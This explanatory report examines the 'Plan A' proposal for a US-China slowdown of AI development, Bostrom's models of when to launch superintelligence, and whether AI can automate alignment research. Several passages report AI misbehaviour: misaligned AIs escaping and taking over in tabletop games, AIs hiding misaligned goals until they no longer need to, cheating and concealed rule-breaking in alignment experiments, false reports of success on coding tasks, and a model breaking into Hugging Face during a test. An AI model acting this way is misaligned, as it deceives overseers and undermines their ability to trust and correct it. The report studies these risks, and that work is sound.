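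The ten-year figure is approximate. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the project had modelled the best length and got a result not very different from ten, but he had forgotten the figure and liked ten partly because it is "a nice round number". He would extend the pause if the alignment work were going badly or the public were frightened, provided the agreement looked stable. He would shorten it if alignment looked good and the next American government had already said it would leave the agreement.

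He says he would favour something much closer to Plan S, the project's version of a halt, if he became convinced that countries could keep such deals going for decades. If he came to think that even a ten-year deal would require blind trust in the Chinese government, he would want to move faster. He and MIRI would both like more time than Plan A gives, and they disagree partly about whether treaties could secure it.

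### Whether regulators can keep getting it right

Plan A depends on regulators judging safety correctly each time they raise the ceiling, and even a small chance of error adds up over many decisions. If they raise it ten times, with a 98% chance of being right each time and independent errors, they have only an 82% chance of making no mistakes. To raise that to 95%, they would need to be right about 99.5% of the time. These numbers are invented, and a mistake need not be fatal if control still holds.

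Even with total transparency, someone would have to notice the evidence of a dangerous step, and it would not always be obvious. In an example imagined by one reader of the scenario, an Indian company publishes a paper on a dataset that made its AI smoother to use. Academics begin to feel that the model has also become smarter, though standard tests do not show it. The American regulator hears about this in the same week as complaints about biased models and data centres that harm fish, while also having to defend American companies against unfair accusations from abroad.

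Kokotajlo agrees that this is the most serious objection. He calls the risk of regulators approving something dangerous "literally our number one concern", ahead of the deal collapsing, and thinks it is greatest in the early years, while regulators have little experience. He replies that any plan to build superintelligence has this problem. Plan A would give regulators more time and information than a race would, and rival companies would have a motive to expose each other's mistakes, much as opposing lawyers do in court. He says anyone who is still too worried about regulators' errors should choose Plan S.

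This is a good argument for Plan A over a race, in which companies would largely judge themselves, but a much weaker one for Plan A over a halt, as Kokotajlo's last remark concedes. Soares, MIRI's president, doubts that the plan would work as written. In comments quoted by thezvi, he says that people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, and would be unlikely to listen if the honest conclusion were that modern methods cannot produce a safe superintelligence. He still sees some value in trying, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a full halt. But the halt would then start with more capable AI in the world than if leaders had chosen it first.

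### What happened in the exercises

The project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Most begin a few months before AI research becomes fully automated, with no agreement in place. The players usually race to superintelligence over six or seven turns, which cover about a year. The person playing the AIs decides whether the AIs are aligned, and misaligned AIs can often take over. Governments have agreed to shut everything down in quite a few games, but usually too late, after an AI had escaped.

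About ten exercises have started instead with the United States and China agreeing in principle to something like Plan A, and the players could then work out the details or abandon the idea. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these have gone much better on average, though a few ended badly. In one, the players limited the computing power for AI development but couldn't see what companies were doing with it. They kept tightening the limit, so few researchers could work with advanced AI and alignment made little progress. After a couple of years, a new American administration removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over during the rush that followed. Kokotajlo thinks something like this happened about twice. In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

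Ten games is a very small sample, and they started by assuming the step that the project considers unlikely. The project also designed the games, and its view of how AI works probably shaped the rules. The games are more useful for finding ways the plan could fail than for estimating its odds. Those with a blunt limit on computing power are also a warning to supporters of a halt, because the players gained several years but had achieved little by the time politics changed.

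### A deal in 2029 may be too late

Plan A's dates depend on when AI would otherwise reach expert level, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts of this have moved earlier during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A later update, published soon after Plan A, shortened the forecasts slightly again. In his July interview, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, which put his median date before the deal in his scenario.

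The project shortened its forecasts again in November 2026, which makes the plan's timing even tighter. In the scenario, the deal comes about a year before companies would have fully automated AI research. Kokotajlo's July odds imply about an even chance that they would do so before the deal. He also warned that a company might make the breakthrough while the two governments were still negotiating.

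A deal in 2029 might therefore come when AI is already close to expert level. That would leave little time for the years of gradual scaling that were supposed to give regulators practice on weaker systems. The parties would have to begin with the pause and rely on control methods that nobody had tested at that level.

These are forecasts, and the project has revised its dates in both directions before. Plan A's principles do not depend on the year. In the scenario, the deal comes in 2029 because AI dominates the 2028 election and a new president takes office the following January. An earlier deal would have to come from the Trump administration, whose accord with AI companies is voluntary and whose talks with China have produced no limits on development.

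By July, Kokotajlo had already changed his mind about the order of events. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. This would start the slowdown sooner, in case AI advances faster than diplomacy. He also expects China to take an American proposal more seriously if the United States has already made some sacrifice. Ngo had criticised the scenario for assuming that Americans would regulate AI only if China did too, when many want regulation anyway.

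As a first measure, Kokotajlo suggests making AI companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps half for research. Officials could check the split without knowing much about AI, and customers might pay less because more computing power would be available to them. He guesses, without having studied it closely, that progress would slow by 25–50%.

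MIRI thinks the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. Kokotajlo expects China to gain less, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones that slowing the American companies would slow them too. This is plausible while Chinese companies are behind, but the effect would weaken once they caught up and had to make their own discoveries.

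The rule might allow enough time for a deal in 2029, but not much more. Suppose it took effect at the start of 2027, and companies would otherwise fully automate AI research at the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median date. Cutting the pace by a quarter would delay full automation by eight months, to about the end of August 2029. Cutting the pace by half would delay it until the end of 2030. The president who takes office in January 2029 would then have between seven months and two years to reach an agreement.

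## The case for a short pause or none

Supporters of a halt or a slowdown mostly count the benefits of delay, but delay also leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, many of those who die during a pause would otherwise have lived for a very long time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped start the modern debate about AI risk, tries to work out how much delay is justified despite these deaths. His models often favour waiting a few months or years, and sometimes not waiting at all.

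Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. Such a patient might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long. Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because someone who declines to play roulette is safe.

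### Counting only people now alive

The paper takes a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people count. On this view, extinction would be terrible because it would kill everyone alive, but the loss of all later generations would not make it worse. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* explains why people are torn about this. Future lives could contain everything that makes present lives valuable, yet no existing person is worse off if nobody creates a future person.

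Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now then offers more expected years of life if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

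In Bostrom's calculation, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy at any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom told readers that the calculation is not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable.

### How long to wait

In practice developers could also launch later, after more safety work. Bostrom's next model weighs the falling risk from AI against the people who die in the meantime. Let p₀ be the risk of extinction from launching today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the launch comes after t years, the expected remaining years of life are

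(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if that comes out negative. The table gives the result for several starting risks and rates of safety progress. A rate of 10% means that each year's work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

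| Safety progress per year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's paper prints 14.3 years for a 95% risk and 1% progress, but a reader noticed that his formula gives 31.4.)

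In this model, a long wait makes sense only when the starting risk is high and safety work is fairly slow. When the work is fast, a short wait is enough to finish it. If it makes almost no progress, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

If the starting risk is 20% and safety progress cuts it by 10% a year, waiting one year lowers the risk of extinction by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die before the launch, and four in five of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the wait also causes a loss of about two points. The gain and the loss are almost equal at first, but the gain shrinks as the remaining risk falls.

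| Wait | Risk at launch | Chance of living until launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% | 1,120 |
| 8 months | 18.6% | 98% | 1,121 |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 88% | 1,094 |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 78% | 1,023 |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 61% | 844 |

The best wait is eight months, but it is only slightly better than the alternatives, adding less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. A five-year wait lowers life expectancy by about 2% but cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 12%. Anyone with even a mild further reason to avoid extinction would probably choose the five-year wait.

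At a starting risk of 50%, the optimal wait in the same model is more than nine years, close to the length of Plan A's slowdown. Someone who shares the level of concern expressed in Plan A could accept all of Bostrom's assumptions so far and still want a long delay.

### Discounting, quality of life and the worst off

Bostrom then adds three refinements. People may care less about the distant future, so he applies a discount of 3% a year. Life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer, so he counts each of those years double. People may also value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth, which makes them less willing to gamble the life they have. The table shows the results as these are added one at a time, with safety progress of 10% a year throughout.

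| Assumptions | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And a life twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And less value for each extra year | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

With all three refinements, the risk of extinction at the best time to launch is still 18–21%. Launching at such a high risk is optimal in the model because everyone in it would die anyway.

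The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom says that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch, and some of them would not live to see a late one. Under his basic formula, the best choice in the worked example is to launch at once for someone with 10 years left to live, and to wait about four years for someone with 60. Many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off, and Bostrom argues that this would make the best date earlier.

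He rejects the opposing view that a person who has lived about seventy years has had a full life and gains little from more. That view would give priority to the young, who have the most to lose if the launch goes wrong. He argues that people tire of old age mostly when it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

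### Move quickly, then pause briefly

The models so far assume that safety work goes at a steady pace. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system ready to deploy, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. He supposes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first four months or so, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that.

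On these figures, the first 1.3 years of work on the finished system remove nearly half the risk. If the system already exists, the best wait is 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. In the 50% case, developers would launch with a 26% chance of killing everyone, because further safety work would reduce the risk too slowly to make up for the people who die during the wait.

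If developers could also choose how fast to reach this point, they should often hurry and then wait, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years, and safety work would remove 5% of the risk each year until then. For a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan in the model is to build the system immediately and then wait 1.3 years.

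Plan A also puts much of its delay at a time when researchers have very capable AI to work with. But it slows development before that point too, and its pause at expert level lasts about five years. Bostrom's shorter pause depends heavily on the burst of early progress, and his rates are illustrative guesses. Hurrying would be a mistake if the finished system turned out to be too dangerous to study, or if pressure kept its developers from pausing once they had it.

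Bostrom prefers that developers follow a rule that responds to evidence rather than fix a date. In another version of the model, developers do not know the true risk but test the system repeatedly as safety work proceeds. If the system already exists, they wait an average of 1.4 years when the true starting risk is 1%, and 8.9 years when it is 99%. The tests are crude and mostly catch clearly terrible systems.

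### How a pause could do harm

In the models, a single planner sets the launch date. Real governments might run a pause badly, and Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one later, when it would help more. Development may move to less careful countries or secret projects. A national security exemption could shift the work to the military, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. A pause might also cause a recession, and he thinks people who expect less from the future may fight harder over what there is.

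He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. The people who decide when to launch will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they may personally gain from waiting a few decades. By then, others with the same reason to wait will have replaced them. Competition would normally prevent this repeated delay, but a strict global agreement removes the competition. A stronger agreement is therefore more likely to continue after the safety work is done.

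Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts present leads at a few months, which limits how long it could last. He also sees some promise in a short agreement between the United States and China, made when dangerous systems are close. Both countries would suspend large training runs while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle.

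One reader replied that much of Bostrom's list describes pauses that fail, and that an effective pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. That is fair, but campaigners cannot guarantee that a pause will be effective. In the formula from the start of this report, most of Bostrom's dangers either lower the chance that the agreement outlasts the work or worsen the odds if the agreement ends early. He does not claim that they rule out a pause, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

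### What the short waits depend on

The basic model overstates how many people die during a short delay. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year because people have 40 years left on average, but most of those deaths will come late in life. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population, which is about a third of the model's rate. With a death rate of 0.8%, his formula gives a best wait of almost eleven years in the worked example, instead of eight months. The best wait would be closer to ten years if the death rate rose as people now alive got older.

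Correcting the death rate downward matters less if life after the launch is much better, because delay then postpones that life for everyone. With discounting and a doubled quality of life, the correction lengthens the best wait from zero to about two years.

The short waits also depend on a successful launch giving people very long lives. If it gave them 60 years of life instead of 1,400, the best wait in the basic example would again be almost eleven years, even at the original death rate. Lives longer than 1,400 years hardly change the result.

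Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would make waiting less harmful. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. One reader complained that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would change the answer so much. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He takes this as another reason to pause as late as possible. It also supports letting people use existing AI during a halt, as MIRI's draft does.

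### If future generations count

The main objection to Bostrom's result is that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Another reader calculated how long the wait should be if people now alive would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. In the worked example, the wait increases from eight months to eleven years. Each person can still expect about 1,008 years of life, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from 18.6% to 6.3%. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, the wait is at least 28 years in every case where safety work makes any progress.

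The change is larger still if the only aim is for humanity to survive. Ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting, but other threats to the species do. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by only as much as the delay would add from other causes. If those causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the best wait in the worked example is 29 years. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then about 96%, compared with 81% for a wait of eight months.

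The best wait depends heavily on the background risk. If that risk is 1% a year, the best wait is only about eight years. If it is 0.1% a year and safety work removes just 1% of the risk from AI each year, the best wait is about 79 years, whereas Bostrom's model gives a best wait of zero.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly weighed the danger of deploying superintelligence against the protection it could offer from other threats. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks, so making AI safer might encourage them to deploy it sooner. Leaders who expected to benefit personally from an early launch would face the same temptation.

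Counting future generations therefore does not always favour a very long pause, but it removes most of the case for hurrying. Bostrom said in the discussion that he does not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying on its own.

Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's model ignores other things people now alive want, such as happy lives for their children and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that many people also want their parents to live longer, which favours an earlier launch. A reader who posts as habryka argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct.

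A defender of the paper replied that most people save, vote and plan their families with little concern for the distant future. But people who care little about how many descendants they have can still care a great deal about whether there are any. Even a modest concern of this kind lengthens the pause in the worked example from months to years.

The comparison with surgery is also limited because a patient chooses for himself, whereas whoever launches superintelligence chooses for everyone, including people who would refuse.

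### Doubts about superintelligence

Many people oppose a long pause because they do not expect superintelligence soon or doubt it would be so powerful. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, found Plan A so implausible that he hardly knew where to begin. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he describes "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who do not, and says each side has trouble believing the other is serious.

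thezvi agrees that people who reject the premise should oppose Plan A and say so. It thinks they are wrong, because superintelligence is probably coming soon and a sufficiently advanced AI could do the things they doubt. But it admits that it has not found an argument that persuades them.

If superintelligence is far away, a halt today would give up useful improvements for no immediate gain in safety. The case for a pause would return later, though, because superintelligence could still be dangerous when it arrives. If superintelligence could never be very powerful, a pause would have little to protect against.

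Lee's doubts also weaken Bostrom's case for hurrying. An AI that is too weak to defeat humanity may also be too weak to cure ageing, so people would lose fewer years of life to a delay. Those who share Lee's view have good reason to oppose a burdensome treaty but little reason to rush.

### Privacy and the terms of a deal

Other critics accept that AI may become extremely powerful and fear what governments would do with control over it. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A would make mass surveillance technically trivial. Governments would have physical access to the data passing through companies' chips in order to check how the chips were being used. If most work, business and politics came to depend on AI, that data would include almost everything people did. The essay compares this to giving the government access to every file on a person's computer.

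Plan A would let some customers use AI without the provider storing their conversations, but the essay considers this protection limited. According to the essay, the plan reserves the equivalent of up to 100,000 H100 chips worldwide for full protection and up to 100 million for a weaker, probabilistic kind, while up to 100 billion would have neither. The plan also bans further advanced models that people could download and run privately. It has elaborate measures to stop the two countries from leaving the deal, but the essay finds no comparable measures to make them respect privacy.

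One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse in a race, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of what they did. He thought only Plan S could seriously be called less frightening in this respect. He added that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on downloadable models and with much more private use. Another participant countered that governments able to carry out the plan would always prefer a version without the privacy. Allowing more private use is a real concession, but the agreement would have to include it and give outsiders a way to check it.

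The essay also argues that the plan is incomplete, because each country could destroy much of the other's computing power but they would have no agreed way to settle disputes before it came to that. In the plan's example of the Chinese AI that learns on the job, the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they reach a compromise. The essay asks whether the idea is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Radar can detect a missile launch, but nothing comparable shows that an AI project has become dangerous, so each government might suspect the other of planning to use its power for some unrelated advantage.

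The essay argues that China probably would not accept such terms. It puts the American lead in AI models at around eight months, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and may not believe that it is about to lose. The plan's author conceded that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but said that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. He said his group had debated how much structure to propose for handling disputes and would welcome a better procedure. He still thought open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation.

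That answer may justify a plan as a starting point for negotiation, but it would not be enough for a government deciding whether to let a rival cripple its economy. These objections apply most strongly to long agreements, which would leave people's privacy and each country's economy exposed for years. A suspension of a few months could rely on inspectors confirming that the largest data centres were idle, and would need far less access to what people do with AI.

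## How long the safety work would take, and whether AI can shorten it

Estimates of N, the time a safe route to superintelligence would take, range from nothing to several decades. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that some people, inside and outside the AI companies, think there is no real problem to solve. Others expect to fix problems as they come up, or to slow down by a few months and still beat China. He himself thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research.

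All of these are judgements. Nobody has ever aligned a mind smarter than its makers, so there is no track record to extrapolate from.

The figures in published plans mostly don't estimate how long safety work would take. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts plans by the political will behind them. His plans are separate from the AI Futures Project's, though some share the same letters. Greenblatt's Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. In his Plan B the American government secures one to three years, and in his Plan C a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. These figures estimate how much time each level of political will could provide. They do not imply that alignment could be finished in nine months, and people who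 have worked out a company-led plan in detail think its most likely outcome is arguably an AI takeover.

### Why a few months would be too short

Kokotajlo's main reason is that some failures may stay hidden. An AI that understands its situation could notice that its goals differ from those its developers intended, and behave well until it no longer needed to. An aligned system and a dangerous one would then produce the same good test results, so developers could not simply run tests and fix whatever went wrong.

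He also expects delays to add up. Several new kinds of AI may come between present systems and superintelligence, and each will need many training runs. If researchers sometimes have to stop, reassess and retrain a system with a different design, a few such restarts could take more than a few months.

Making AI safer can also take more computing power or time. In Kokotajlo's illustration, AIs that reason in streams of numbers might be five times as efficient as AIs that reason in readable text. Developers who kept the readable text would then need five times the computing power, or more time, to get the same result. Checking training data also takes time. Some of the coding exercises that companies use are impossible to solve in the intended way, so an AI can earn a reward only by cheating. Companies remove these exercises when they find them, but in a race they have little time to look.

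These are good reasons to expect a safe route to take longer than the fastest one, but they give little indication of how much longer. Four restarts would take a year in total if each lasted three months, or four years if each lasted a year. The time needed to deal with hidden failures is harder to estimate, because extra time does not help unless somebody finds a way to detect them.

### How expert-level AI could shorten the work

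Plan A would pause AI at expert level and have AIs do most of the research during the pause. Kokotajlo describes a sequence that would take up most of the 2030s. Once developers had their AIs under control, they would probably find that the AIs were misaligned, though not completely evil. For example, an AI might be dishonest at times because of something in its training.

The next stage would look like ordinary science. Researchers would change the training, see how the AI's behaviour changed, and study its inner workings. They could also redesign AIs to depend more heavily on readable reasoning. Kokotajlo is optimistic that a couple of years of this work, with huge investment, would produce expert-level AIs with a very strong aversion to lying. He imagines textbooks that explain when in training an AI learns the concept of honesty and when it starts to act on it.

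Kokotajlo calls such AIs non-robustly aligned, because nobody could prove that they would stay honest in untested situations or design their successors without mistakes. In the last stage, perhaps a billion of them, thinking 100 times as fast as people, would look for something more dependable, possibly AIs that are only partly neural networks or not neural networks at all. He finds it plausible that they would succeed within a few years, but allows that no robust solution may exist.

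An AI that thinks 100 times faster than a human would do 300 years of human thinking in three years, but its speed would not shorten training runs or human reviews. Suppose human researchers alone would need 30 years, and AI makes part of their work 100 times faster while the rest takes as long as before.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.8 years |
| 90% | 3.3 years |
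| 70% | 9.2 years |
| 50% | 15.2 years |

The 30-year figure is invented, but the pattern holds for any starting point. Once AI is fast, making it faster barely shortens the pause, because the length then depends almost entirely on the work that AI cannot speed up. Kokotajlo's "few years" therefore implies that very little alignment research must wait for slow experiments or human judgement. One sceptic expects skilled researchers to spend much of their time training AIs and checking their work, and guesses that AI would speed up alignment research at most threefold, which would cut 30 years to ten at best. They also think AI might slow the field down if its mistakes got past reviewers.

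### Whether the answers would be right

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea in their book, arguing that an AI would have to exceed humanity's geniuses to solve alignment, and that nobody should build or trust such an AI before alignment is solved. They say a human-level AI could not solve it and, if it were honest, would tell its users so.

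Supporters reply that no single AI has to solve the whole problem. An AI reliable enough to help align a slightly better successor may be enough, because the successor can then do the same for the next one. This reply is reasonable, but the plan needs a trustworthy AI to start with. According to Kokotajlo, the people he has talked to at MIRI expect the plan to fail at that step, because human decision makers would approve AIs that only seemed to be aligned.

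Soares expects the research in Plan A to settle on wrong answers. He nevertheless calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, in remarks thezvi quotes. He says attempting it "doesn't look completely fatal", because an especially competent and lucky humanity might heed the warning signs and switch to a full shutdown in time.

AIs could produce wrong answers without intending to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines what could go wrong even if AIs don't sabotage research. It focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers cannot safely put a powerful AI in a position to do great harm and watch what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments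 on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the powerful AI.

Somebody also has to combine the evidence, and AI-generated studies may share more hidden assumptions than human ones, because the AIs doing them share training data and methods. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a new AI is secretly plotting against its developers, and that each of ten reassuring papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and reveal nothing, it falls only to about 5%. Treating the papers as independent would then understate the risk about fiftyfold, even if every paper was competent.

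Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers may miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Developers train AIs to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that people overlook. AIs also make mistakes that few human researchers would make. For example, one might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the AI under examination that it is being tested. Eventually, the arguments may become too difficult for any human to follow.

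Human research has errors too, and most sciences correct them over time, but alignment researchers may not get the chance. This is a strong reason not to trust research done by AI just because it looks convincing. AI could still help with alignment, since much of the work consists of writing code and running experiments that people can check.

The essay *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* raises another objection, that AI is unlikely to speed up alignment research before it speeds up capabilities research. Capabilities research usually has a score that quickly shows whether an idea has worked, while alignment research often does not. This objection most weakens plans to solve alignment during a race. In a pause, governments would hold capabilities fixed while alignment research caught up, provided existing AIs were good enough at that research.

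### What AI has done so far

AI is already good at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AIs on eight open-ended problems in AI research, including selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the study compared each AI with the best human attempt at each problem.

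The best AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human.

The quality of the final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of speeding up. The problems also came with a clear score, which alignment research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. The strongest humans began by measuring how much results varied by chance, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

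None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human submissions. The test probably gave nobody much room to invent anything, so it is weak evidence that AI cannot find the new ideas that alignment needs. It also started from problems that people had already chosen, so it did not measure whether AI can tell which problems are worth solving.

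An AI that chooses good experiments can speed up capabilities as well as safety. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. Without a pause, AIs that are better at research may shorten both the safety work and the time available for it.

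Two experiments have measured AI's contribution to alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which a weak AI helps to train a stronger one, much as humans might one day have to supervise a superintelligence. A method scores 0 if the strong AI ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it performs as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after working on existing methods for seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

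The best method they found also worked on mathematics (0.94) and less well on coding (0.47). But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a model in commercial use. The company tested only one idea on that model and thinks the failure may reflect the limits of an early trial. It also says AI researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given, which is a serious weakness when their methods have to carry over to much more capable systems.

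The second experiment had better results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AIs try to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round safety rules. Five AIs worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, training the model and sharing their results. Their best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on tests the AIs had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

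For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which humans made proposals, and the AIs took 6.4 hours on average to do so. However, the humans could not test and improve their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also chose faults that existing tests could measure, which they distinguish from the harder problem of supervising an AI whose work people cannot judge.

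So AI can now do useful alignment research when people supply a good measure of success. Anthropic thinks the bottleneck is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing the evaluations. If so, N will depend increasingly on how fast people can work out what to measure. In its announcement of the second experiment, the company calls measuring success in alignment research "enormously challenging."

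AIs have also cheated in this kind of work. In the weak-teacher experiment, one AI noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to give that answer and ignore its teacher. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 AI work sessions. Some AIs resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and others hid that they had broken a rule. The experimenters excluded the cases they detected, but they may have missed others.

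Harder tasks seem to make the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Both companies have since released newer models. Kokotajlo thinks the model that broke into Hugging Face during a test, in the OpenAI incident described earlier, was probably obsessed with getting a high score. That trait is dangerous in an alignment researcher, because a wrong answer can score as well as a right one on the field's most important questions.

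### Making people smarter instead

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather make human researchers more intelligent. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they argue that the main obstacle is scientists' habit of learning by trial and error, because humanity has to get superintelligence right on the first try. They want researchers intelligent enough never to expect a project to finish on time unless it will, and never to accept a false theory because everyone around them believes it. This route would not require anyone to trust an AI, and they say the technology for it is already becoming available and poses no serious risk to the world. They do not say how long it would take.

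Parents could select or edit embryos to have enhanced children. Other proposals would enhance living adults by changing their genes or connecting their brains to computers. In the online discussion of Plan A, advocates have claimed large gains. One considers it very likely that embryo methods could raise intelligence by two standard deviations, and fairly likely that they could raise it by three to six. A standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ test, and only about one person in 740 scores three or more standard deviations above the average.

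Simple embryo selection cannot produce gains that large. In the standard model of inheritance, the expected gain in IQ points from choosing the best-scoring embryo is

gain = 15 × i × r × √½

Here i is how far the best embryo in the batch scores above the batch average, in standard deviations (about 1.54 for ten embryos), and r is the correlation between the genetic test's score and intelligence. The √½ is there because siblings differ less than strangers do. If the test accounts for 10% of the variation in intelligence, r is 0.32 and picking the best of ten embryos gains about 5 IQ points. Even if the test captured every genetic effect, and genes accounted for half of all variation, the gain would be 11 or 12 points. A gain of three standard deviations would then require choosing from more than half a billion embryos.

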